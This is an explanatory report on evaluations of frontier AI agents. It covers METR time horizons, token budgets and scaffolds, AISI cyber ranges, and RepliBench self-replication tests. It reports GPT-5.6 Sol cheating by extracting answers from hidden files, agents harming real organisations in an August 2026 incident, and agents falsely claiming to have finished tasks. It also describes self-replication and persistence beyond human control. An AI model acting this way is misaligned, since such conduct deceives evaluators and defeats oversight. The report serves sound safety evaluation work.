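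METR had run into the same difficulty a few months earlier. Its February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, twice the figure for GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact. The choice of tasks also had a large effect. When METR left out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, while those of most other models hardly changed.

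Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its measurements unreliable above that length. The Decoder noted that only five of METR's 228 tasks were that long.

### A jump or a faster trend?

AISI counts the results of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps it has seen since it began testing. The two models come from different companies, so a peculiarity of one developer's training is unlikely to explain both. But AISI tested them in the same spring, so they add little more than one new point to a chart of progress over time. Only results from later models can show whether progress has sped up permanently or jumped once before returning to its old pace.

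AISI has published little evidence on whether the trend has changed, and its posts up to late October 2026 include no new estimate of the cyber horizon. It did compare the leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the narrow cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. No open-weight model in the comparison had matched the April results, but with a lag of several months, that would be expected whether or not the trend had changed.

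*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a more recent AISI figure, a time horizon of 30 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on mathematics problems. The model had to solve these without writing out its reasoning, so the figure does not belong in the series for agents working on security tasks.

METR's first result after Mythos Preview was ambiguous. In June 2026, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours, which would suggest a pause after the April jump. However, the model had often tried to cheat, for example by extracting the expected answer from hidden files, and METR counted those attempts as failures. Counting them as successes would have raised the estimate to more than 270 hours. The result is therefore consistent with either account of the trend.

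On 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results using a better set of tasks. Newsroom America reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, on which models did worse than at coding. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says that GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

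A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, and is somewhat faster than the 4.2 months that AISI had derived from METR's earlier data. The horizons of individual models imply a similar rate. If Mythos Preview's horizon was 16 hours in April and GPT-6 Astra's was 40 hours by September, the horizon grew two and a half times in about five months, doubling every 3.8 months. The true growth could have been slower, because 16 hours was a minimum and METR has changed its tasks. Even so, progress on software does not seem to have stalled after April, and there is no sign of a second leap of the same size.

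METR also found signs of faster progress at Anthropic. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that METR plotted the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three stronger than any public model. From about October 2025, scores rose roughly twice as fast as before, though METR's range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times.

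Internal models fill in the record around Mythos Preview. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the newsletter author thezvi argues that with these models included, the data no longer fit the view that Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged, though one can argue for that view from public models alone. The change also began about six months before Mythos Preview came out, which is hard to explain by a jump that started in April.

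This evidence is a limited guide to AISI's cyber trend because it covers only one developer and uses a combined index of benchmark scores. A line twice as steep on that index does not mean that time horizons double in half the time. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, together with METR's November update, this evidence makes a lasting increase in pace more likely than a one-off jump, at least for software and AI research.

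Finding out whether the same holds for cyber tasks will require tests that the strongest models can still fail. AISI is building harder tests, including simulated networks with active defences.

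## How much do results depend on the computing budget and the scaffold?

AISI's estimate that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months applies to agents using a simple scaffold and at most 2.5 million tokens per task. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared this limit with one of 50 million tokens. The higher limit made the best models' horizon about seven times longer and made progress from one model to the next look faster. An agent may therefore fail a task because the model can't do it or because the testers stopped it too soon.

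### One long run or several short ones

Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while working on a task, rather than during training. Testers usually count it in tokens. An agent can use extra tokens on one longer run, which gives it room to check its work, fix mistakes and change its approach. Testers can also divide the same tokens among several separate attempts and count the task as solved if any of them succeeds.

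In the rainfall task described earlier, an agent about to submit 3 March as its answer could use a longer run to recheck the files and notice the odd October readings. Separate attempts help only if the agent sometimes gets the task right. If it succeeds in 30% of runs, five attempts will include at least one success 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5).

Whether an agent does better by making several separate attempts or by revising its code after feedback depends partly on the computing budget. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared the two methods on 15 hard programming tasks, using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens per task, the best of several attempts solved 80% of the tasks, and a single agent revising its code solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the single agent did better, solving 93% compared with 78%.

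The advantage of a long run can shrink again at very large budgets. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured this for four agent systems on four benchmarks using Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Making ten times as many independent attempts always adds 400 points, because if ten attempts compete against one equally good attempt, the best of the eleven is ten times as likely to come from the ten. With small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points from a tenfold increase in tokens. At the largest budgets, all of them gained less than 400, so the extra tokens would have been better used on new attempts.

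Long runs also use many tokens, because the scaffold resends the growing record at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text and nothing is deleted, the total number of tokens grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so a run twice as long uses about four times as many. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) cites this growth as a reason why separate attempts can be the better choice on a fixed budget.

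### When larger budgets began to matter

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to raise token limits, because most models soon stopped making progress. In a joint exercise by the international network of institutes, a much larger budget barely improved one model's results on Cybench, a public set of security challenges. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), progress in that exercise slowed markedly after 150,000 tokens, and most successes came within 2.5 million.

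AISI and the AI security company Irregular got a different result with newer models. They ran some of their private cyber tasks with limits of 50 million tokens (AISI) and 1,000 turns (Irregular). AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than was typical in the field. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens.

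In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

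With the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular proposes judging a budget by its cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose that 5% of runs succeed with a $2 budget, 30% with $10 and 40% with $30. If every run uses its full budget, a success costs $40, about $33 and $75 respectively. The $10 budget is the most economical, but a test limited to it would not show everything the model can do.

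AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely, and that the results may not apply outside cyber security.

### What more tokens bought on seven benchmarks

AISI then looked at other fields. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. Each model attempted all 398 tasks five times under each of two conditions, for a total of almost 24,000 runs. In one condition, the scaffold reported after each submission whether the answer was right, or gave a partial score on the medical tasks. In the other, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, an agent could keep submitting until it was told its answer was right, ran out of tokens or kept repeating itself.

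The researchers added AISI's existing data on two cyber benchmarks. Ten models had attempted 71 narrow cyber tasks, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated company network. This brought the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks, with limits from 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. The scaffold kept long runs going by using compaction, in which the model replaces the earlier part of its record with a summary.

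For the five main benchmarks, the study compared scores at the new limits with scores at the limits that testers typically use:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Typical limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
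| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The gains on the two software benchmarks are small mainly because testers already use large budgets for them. AISI starts its own comparison at 1 million tokens and reports that performance on software tasks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

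On HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens. All six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on the narrow cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program, and the agents had no tools for checking their advice on HealthBench. But McFadyen and colleagues do not rule out that the scaffold or the automatic grader caused the plateau.

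Part of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam comes from repeated guessing. The study counts a run as a success if any of its submissions is right, and agents' scores on this benchmark were still rising after ten submissions. The larger budget added 15.5 points when the scaffold gave agents feedback on which answers were wrong, and 8.3 points when it did not. The lower figure is the better guide to performance on questions whose answers nobody knows yet, but it still includes right answers that the agent later abandoned. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

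The researchers also calculated the effect of dividing each benchmark's full budget among ten separate attempts. The success rate on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only about three points. Some of the newest models did worse with the divided budget. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, solved more on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench with one long run than with ten short ones, presumably because a tenth of the budget was not enough to finish the harder tasks.

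Newer models benefited from large budgets mainly because they could solve harder tasks and solve them more consistently. They solved more tasks than older models on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, which left out The Last Ones. They were more consistent on every benchmark except HealthBench, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four of the six. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on some individual tasks, which can't be seen in the averages.

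### Time horizons at 2.5 and 50 million tokens

For the most capable models, AISI estimates an 80% time horizon on cyber tasks of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The horizon grew sevenfold with 20 times the tokens, which is on average a little under 60% per doubling of the budget. For another recent model, the same increase in tokens lengthened the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, or about 50% per doubling.

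The Lyptus Research study mentioned earlier found a slightly stronger effect for GPT-5.3 Codex, about 70% per doubling. But according to the summary *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, Lyptus reran only the tasks the model had failed. The model therefore got a second attempt as well as more tokens, which probably exaggerates the effect of the budget.

The 14-hour figure is less certain than the 2-hour one. It exceeds the longest task in AISI's suite, which takes an expert 12 hours. In May, AISI could not calculate horizons without the lower limit. Its July analysis used a penalised logistic fit, which discourages extreme curves and so gives a finite answer even when there are hardly any failures, but the result depends partly on the strength of the penalty. The sevenfold increase suggests that the budget matters a great deal, though the exact ratio is uncertain.

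AISI calculated the horizons for smaller budgets by cutting off longer runs and counting any success after the limit as a failure. This avoids a separate set of runs for each budget, but METR (2026), in a July review of ability measures, warns that it can give different results from running the agent with the smaller budget. A person with a day to finish a job works differently from one with a week, and an agent told its limit might too. The low-budget horizons could therefore be somewhat too short.

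The budget also changes the apparent speed of progress. For models released in the year to July 2026, the trend is about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In the time the low-budget horizon takes to quadruple (two doublings), the high-budget horizon would grow about ninefold (3.2 doublings).

The 4.7-month doubling time and the 60% comparison cover different periods, so dividing 4.7 by 1.6 does not show that the high-budget horizon doubles every 2.9 months. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024 and ends before Mythos Preview, while the 60% comparison covers a later year in which that model came out. A valid conversion would need the low-budget doubling time for the models and year in the 60% comparison.

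### Why a fixed limit cuts off long tasks first

The longer a task takes a person, the more tokens an agent needs. AISI found that this holds even when counting only the successful run that used the fewest tokens on each task, across all models. If a task needs at least 5 million tokens, every run limited to 2.5 million will fail, however capable the model is, but the same limit won't affect a five-minute task. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

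How steeply the minimum rises is unclear, because AISI's published numbers do not fit together. AISI describes the relation as a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If tokens are the quantity that depends on time, this means

tokens = c × (human time)^a, with a between 0.7 and 1.0

where c is a constant. Suppose a one-minute task costs 5,000 tokens. A one-hour task, which is 60 times longer, should then cost between 88,000 and 300,000. Yet AISI's own examples are thousands of tokens for a minute and millions for an hour. A thousandfold rise in tokens over a 60-fold rise in time implies an exponent of about 1.7. Even if the minute costs 9,000 tokens and the hour only 1 million, the exponent is 1.15.

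One possible explanation is that AISI calculated the exponent the other way round, with human time as a function of tokens. An exponent of 0.7 in that direction becomes 1/0.7, or about 1.43, in the formula above. The one-hour task would then need about 1.7 million tokens, in line with AISI's examples. *Think Fast* (2026) also reports its result in this direction. It compared models' time horizons with the number of reasoning tokens that questions require and found a slope of 0.85, so a tenfold longer horizon goes with about 15 times the tokens. The comparison is loose because *Think Fast* used questions rather than agent tasks.

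The change in AISI's time horizons also suggests a steeper relation. If tokens were the only obstacle and the exponent were 1.0, twenty times the tokens should have made the horizon twenty times longer. The horizon grew sevenfold, which corresponds to an exponent of about 1.5. However, agents also fail for reasons that more tokens cannot fix, and those failures would shrink the gain whatever the exponent. AISI said in July that the full analysis was forthcoming.

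A 40-hour task would need 40 times as many tokens as a one-hour task if the exponent were 1.0, but about 175 times as many if it were 1.4. The data may understate the exponent, because a long task that needs more tokens than any tester allowed can't be recorded as a success.

Computing bills can rise because developers spend more on the same task or because agents take on larger tasks, just as a person costs more to employ for a week than for an hour. A higher bill alone therefore doesn't show that developers are buying progress with ever more computing. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* draws this distinction and argues that most recent progress probably does not come from an unsustainable rise in spending on the same task.

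### What a better scaffold adds

Improving the scaffold, the software around a model, can improve results as much as a larger budget. For its December 2025 report, UK AISI spent two weeks refining a leading model's scaffold, changing the model's instructions, its command-line tool and the way it organised longer work. The model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points with the same limit of 2.5 million tokens.

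The better scaffold also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens that an unrefined scaffold needed. At that success rate, improving the scaffold had the same effect as increasing the token budget almost eightfold. AISI measured this on a development set, so the gain on unfamiliar tasks may be smaller.

Scaffolds by outside developers had an even larger effect on SWE-bench, a public software engineering benchmark. AISI compared the strongest model in a basic scaffold with the strongest agent available. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. For much of the period, a new model in a basic scaffold did not match the best agent built on the previous generation. A government test of a new model could therefore have given a lower score than some users were already getting from an older model.

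The gap had narrowed by the end of 2025, possibly because newer models need less help. But UK AISI could not rule out that the benchmark had become too easy to show a difference, or that developers had not yet built good scaffolds for the newest models.

The effects of budget and scaffold are hard to separate. Without compaction, for instance, a long run would end once its record no longer fitted into the model's context window (the amount of text it can read at once), even if tokens remained in the budget. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple scaffold throughout, so they regard the gains they measured as a minimum.

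### A fixed limit or a whole curve?

AISI's 2.5-million-token limit keeps horizons measurable and comparable over time, and it also saves money and time. In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens each were enough to distinguish successive generations of models. The full evaluation ran each of 107 tasks five times with a limit of 50 million tokens per run, so it could use up to 27 billion tokens, compared with 20 million for the short version.

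A low token limit understates progress because newer models gain more from extra tokens. Any fixed limit also leaves open whether a weak result reflects the model or the budget. METR considers a single score good enough when performance barely changes with spending, but not when it keeps rising. On AISI's cyber tasks, performance was still rising at 50 million tokens.

Evaluators can instead publish a capability curve, which shows the success rate at every budget up to a high limit. If the curve is still climbing at the end, the last score is a minimum estimate of what the agent can do. If it has flattened, more tokens are unlikely to help in that set-up, although a better scaffold still might. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations of models at equal budgets over a wide range.

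Curves cost more to produce, but time is a bigger obstacle than money. At AISI's average of $10 a run, the 535 runs of the full evaluation would cost about $5,000 per model. Developers release new models quickly, and long runs delay the results. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that ends testing where an estimate is already precise and continues where it is still uncertain. AISI is also trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs, but Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which tasks a new model will be the first to solve.

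AISI now tests the most capable models at several token budgets. Results at the 2.5-million-token limit are still useful for comparing new models with earlier ones, as long as the new models still fail some of the tasks. But a run with twenty times that limit costs about as much as a lunch, so these results are a poor guide to what a determined user could achieve today.

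## Can agents carry a long simulated attack through to the end?

The longest task in AISI's narrow cyber suite takes an expert about 12 hours and has a single goal. AISI points out that a real intrusion links dozens of steps across many machines and can take skilled people days or weeks. It tests such sustained work on cyber ranges. In 2025, models rarely got past the early stages of a range. By December 2026, two models had solved AISI's hardest range in every run they finished, although no human defenders were watching and the agents started from an easier position than AISI intended.

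### Why a chain is harder than its separate steps

The rainfall task described earlier would become a small chain if the agent needed each answer for the next question. Suppose it had to use the date of the wettest day to choose a river-level record, use that record to work out which bridge flooded, and then find the bridge's repair bill. An agent that wrongly settled on 3 March would open the wrong river record. It might find a plausible bridge and continue for a long time before reaching a result that contradicts the earlier ones. To recover, it would have to suspect an answer it gave much earlier, correct it and redo everything that followed.

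If a tester split the same work into three separate tasks, the second would start with the correct date, and the mistake would make the agent fail only one of the three.

In a range, nobody tells the agent where one step ends and the next begins. It has to choose what to try, notice when an idea isn't working and remember details it may need hours later. Remembering gets harder as a run goes on. If the scaffold uses compaction, the agent loses any detail the summary leaves out.

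Small differences in ability become large over a long chain of steps. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting through each of 32 steps would finish the whole chain 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish 72% of the time. An improvement that would hardly show on separate tasks can therefore turn a range that an agent rarely solves into one that it usually solves. These figures are only an illustration, because real steps are not equally hard and an agent can retry a step within the same run.

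AISI counts complete solutions and also the steps or flags an agent completes before its run ends. The step count distinguishes a model that fails immediately from one that fails near the end. It is a rough measure, because an agent that can't get past one hard step gets no credit for later steps it could have completed.

### From the first flags to the halfway point

UK AISI's December 2025 report gave results for the first three flags of a nine-flag range. Models were getting better at finding the easiest of the three, but their success rates on the other two were still low. AISI reported performance on each flag in isolation, so the rates are probably not low just because agents failed at the first flag.

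In March 2026, UK AISI published a study of seven models on two of its own ranges, The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. No model had yet finished either.

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first look around to full control. AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete it, an average of about 38 minutes per step. Many of the tasks in the narrow suite take longer than that, so having to complete 32 steps in sequence accounts for much of the difficulty. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in places such as factories and power stations. It has only seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, but it has proved harder to finish.

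The best model before April 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones. AISI gave it ten runs with up to 100 million tokens each, 40 times the limit in the narrow suite. The comparison with older models is uneven because AISI ran several of them only five times at 100 million tokens and stopped Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o at 10 million.

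All the models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, so part of the gap between old and new models may come from the budgets. AISI limited the two oldest models to 10 million tokens, but finishing The Last Ones range took 30 million. Even the first model to solve the range would not have finished it within the older models' limit.

### The first complete solutions

That model was Claude Mythos Preview, which AISI reported on in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second at the end of the month, when it solved The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs, as recorded in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI published new counts for both models, and these differ from the earlier ones:

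| Model | Date of report | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier checkpoint | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | Not solved |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 2 of 10 | Not solved |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | No solution reported |

The earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Three of its ten runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average. Most of Mythos Preview's lead therefore came from the three runs it finished. This would be consistent with a difficult stretch in the second half of the chain that only some runs got through, though averages can't show where each run stopped.

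GPT-5.5 also averaged about 22 steps with 100 million tokens, according to The Decoder. This average includes all ten runs, even those that failed, so it is better evidence of how close the two models were than their counts of two and three complete solutions. AISI concluded that the recent gains were not confined to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

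Both models did better on separate tasks than on a long simulated attack. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks in the narrow suite, but its newer checkpoint failed four times in ten on The Last Ones range, even with up to 40 times the tokens. GPT-5.5 did almost as well on those six tasks but failed seven times in ten on the range.

The range is longer than any of the six tasks, which could explain part of the difference. Even so, a near-perfect score on tasks of eight to twelve hours was a poor predictor of success on a twenty-hour chain. Models may also rank differently on separate tasks than on the range. Axios reported that GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview on various capture-the-flag challenges, although it solved The Last Ones slightly less often.

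### Two checkpoints with the same name

The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint doubled the earlier one's score on The Last Ones, but ten attempts is a small sample. If both checkpoints had a 45% chance of success on each attempt, the newer one would still finish at least three solutions ahead in about one comparison in eight. GPT-5.5's count also rose from two to three between the two reports, although AISI mentioned no new version of that model. A change that small could easily be chance.

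The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, while the earlier one never solved it. This makes it more likely that the model really improved, so its April and May results are not interchangeable.

Cooling Tower contains office computers as well as industrial equipment, and in the earlier failed attempt the agent got stuck in the office part. AISI therefore cautioned that the failure did not show that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint had to get through both parts to finish, so its three solutions were the first evidence from this range that a model could handle the industrial part as well.

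Both ranges were easy targets in other respects. The agents started with access to the network, and the networks lacked active defenders and much of the defensive software that companies use. Agents were also not penalised for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended one. AISI also expected that it would no longer be able to distinguish between the strongest models using ranges without defences, and it began building harder ones.

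### A network with no planned way in

The hardest of the new ranges is Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections and several layers of protection. The agent's goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* notes that AISI gave the agent no guidance beyond that goal.

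The builders of a cyber range usually plant weaknesses that form a route from start to finish, so they know a solution exists and can count how many of its steps an agent completes. AISI deliberately planted no such route in Zero Energy, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026). An agent therefore had to find weaknesses that the builders did not know about, as an intruder into a real network would. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the models were too weak or the network had no way in.

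AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 runs it finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, but a model solved it the first time AISI used the range.

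GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429 per solution, so the newer model took a little over a third of the time and cost about 40% as much. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Several news reports gave the time for this run, about five hours, as the model's time.

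These are the agents' own working hours, so they can't be compared with the 20 expert hours for The Last Ones. The token count is easier to compare with other tests. At AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra would have ended after about 3% of its work.

The agents also behaved in ways that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. When they could not get past a service, they formed hypotheses about it and designed experiments to test them. They combined findings from different parts of the network and built or repaired their own tools. Help Net Security reports that AISI takes this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. One would expect a range without a planted route to require this behaviour, so the new design may have brought out an ability that models had little reason to use on earlier ranges.

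### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI misconfigured part of the network, so the agents could reach protected internal systems without first taking over the machines at the network's outer edge, though they still had no login details. Security testers call this kind of start "assumed compromise" because the test begins as if an intruder had already got in. The results therefore do not show that either model can break into Zero Energy from outside.

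The error matters less when comparing Zero Energy with the earlier ranges, because agents on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also started with access to the network. AISI chose that starting point for the earlier ranges, but agents in Zero Energy were supposed to gain access themselves, and the error let them skip that step. Mathur reports that for the next version, AISI will isolate the parts of the network more strictly and test agents from two starting positions, one outside and one inside.

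Several other conditions also made the task easier than a real attack would be:

- Automated protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded to what the agents did.
- AISI had switched off some of the protections built into Windows, because they did not work well on its simulated machines.
- The machines had none of the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
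- OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were disabled.

The lack of a security team is probably the most important of these. The median run lasted 15 hours with one model and almost 43 with the other, which would give a watchful team time to notice an intruder and shut it out. Agents that expected a response might have worked more quietly, but Zero Energy did not test whether they could.

Some conditions made the task harder. The agents had no internet connection, so they could not look up published research or download tools. Internet access had been standard in AISI's cyber tests before an August 2026 incident in which, according to UK AISI, agents acted against real people and organisations. The network also had no real users and none of the neglected old systems found in most organisations. A better scaffold, a larger budget or a human adviser might have improved the agents' results.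 AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times.

That description fits the models' ability on this network but not the risk they pose to a defended organisation, because nobody knows how much a security team would have reduced their success rate. The simulated network was also small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, while most organisations now rely on cloud services for logins and security. An agent that did well on Zero Energy might find a network that uses these services easier or harder.

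### What the result still shows

Most of these objections don't affect the comparison between the three models. All three faced the same missing defenders and disabled protections, which should have helped GPT-5.6 Sol as much as the two Astra models. The same is presumably true of the misconfiguration, unless AISI changed the network between runs. The easy conditions therefore can't explain why Sol failed every time while both of its successors solved the range in every run they finished.

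The jump from solving no attempts to solving all of them may reflect a smaller change in underlying ability. Because every step in a chain must succeed, an agent that gets somewhat better at each one can become far more likely to reach the end. Sol may instead have lacked one ability that every route required. In either case, the practical difference is large, because only a finished attack achieves its goal.

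The result also shows that an agent can carry out a long task without a planned route or human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in every run, and the median run took 15 hours. In April, the best model had finished an easier range in three runs out of ten. The newer models were much more consistent on a harder network, although the two ranges differ too much to calculate a rate of improvement.

The misconfiguration weakens the claim that the agents defeated a hardened network, but real networks contain mistakes too, and intruders look for them. The result is good evidence that these models can find and use weaknesses that nobody planted, but weaker evidence of how they would do against a network configured as intended.

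### How the National Cyber Security Centre read it

The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, argued that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh also wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today, or offer evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

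Haigh nevertheless thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. This judgement goes beyond what AISI measured and rests on the NCSC's knowledge of how organisations protect themselves in practice. Haigh also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The argument is stronger for organisations with weak protection and nobody watching for intruders than for those with an active security team, because the former's networks more closely resemble the test conditions.

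Haigh also expected open-weight models to reach a comparable level during 2027. According to Help Net Security, he based this on AISI reporting that these models trail the best closed models by four to six months. The date is less certain than the lag suggests, because AISI's July comparison, which put the lag at four to seven months, used self-contained tasks. The results from The Last Ones show that a model can do very well on such tasks and still fail on a long chain. If open-weight models do catch up, it will matter less that AISI tested the Astra models without safeguards, because users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves.

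The NCSC advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. It also told them to fix weaknesses within hours instead of days, watch their networks continuously, and disconnect old systems they can't monitor or update. Haigh acknowledged that none of these measures is new, but said organisations now need to carry them out more urgently.

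## What can agents do alone in research and self-replication tests?

Governments have published fewer tests of agents outside cyber security, and many of those results are older. In 2025, agents could do many of the steps of self-replication and of a biological design task, but could not complete either from start to finish. In 2026, they completed some whole tasks, but not an original piece of AI research.

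### The skills needed for self-replication

An AI system that could copy itself across the internet might be hard to shut down, because deleting one copy would leave the others running. AISI's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, introduced 20 evaluations to give early warning of this ability. AISI divided it into four areas:

- **Obtaining weights:** getting hold of the numbers that make up the trained model.
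- **Obtaining resources:** acquiring the money or computing power to run a copy.
- **Replicating onto new computers:** installing a copy that works.
- **Persistence:** keeping the copy running, and out of human control, for a long time.

The agents work in a sandbox, with simulated versions of outside services where possible. AISI tests the skills needed for self-replication separately and does not test the whole process. A model that lacks an essential skill probably can't replicate itself, but a model that passes every test might still fail to combine the skills.

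In the first round, AISI tested seven models. The best scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only 9 when given the hardest versions. These are Pass@10 scores, which count a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, so they are usually higher than average success rates.

In its December 2025 report, UK AISI gave average success rates for 11 of the evaluations, which together cover all four areas. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

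The strongest models did best at the early stages of self-replication, obtaining money and computing power. They struggled with the later stages, installing copies on new machines and keeping access to them. AISI noticed that models did well on tasks with a well-defined interface, such as a provider's website. Even in the early stages, though, every model in the first round failed a simulated version of the identity check that financial services require, so AISI expected models to have trouble using the ordinary financial system without human help.

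Because of this unevenness, an average of 60% is a poor measure of how often a model could make a lasting copy of itself. A model that is good at obtaining money still fails if it can't install the copy.

Agents may have failed some tasks for reasons other than a lack of skill. They sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or stopped early despite instructions to continue. Others noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to go on, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. Refusing a task gets the same score as being unable to do it, so the scores may understate what the models could do. As of December 2025, UK AISI had seen no evidence of models trying to replicate unprompted.

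AISI's posts up to late October 2026 include no newer results from RepliBench or its wider autonomy tests, so the latest figures describe models more than a year old. AISI publishes only part of its work and may have tested newer models privately.

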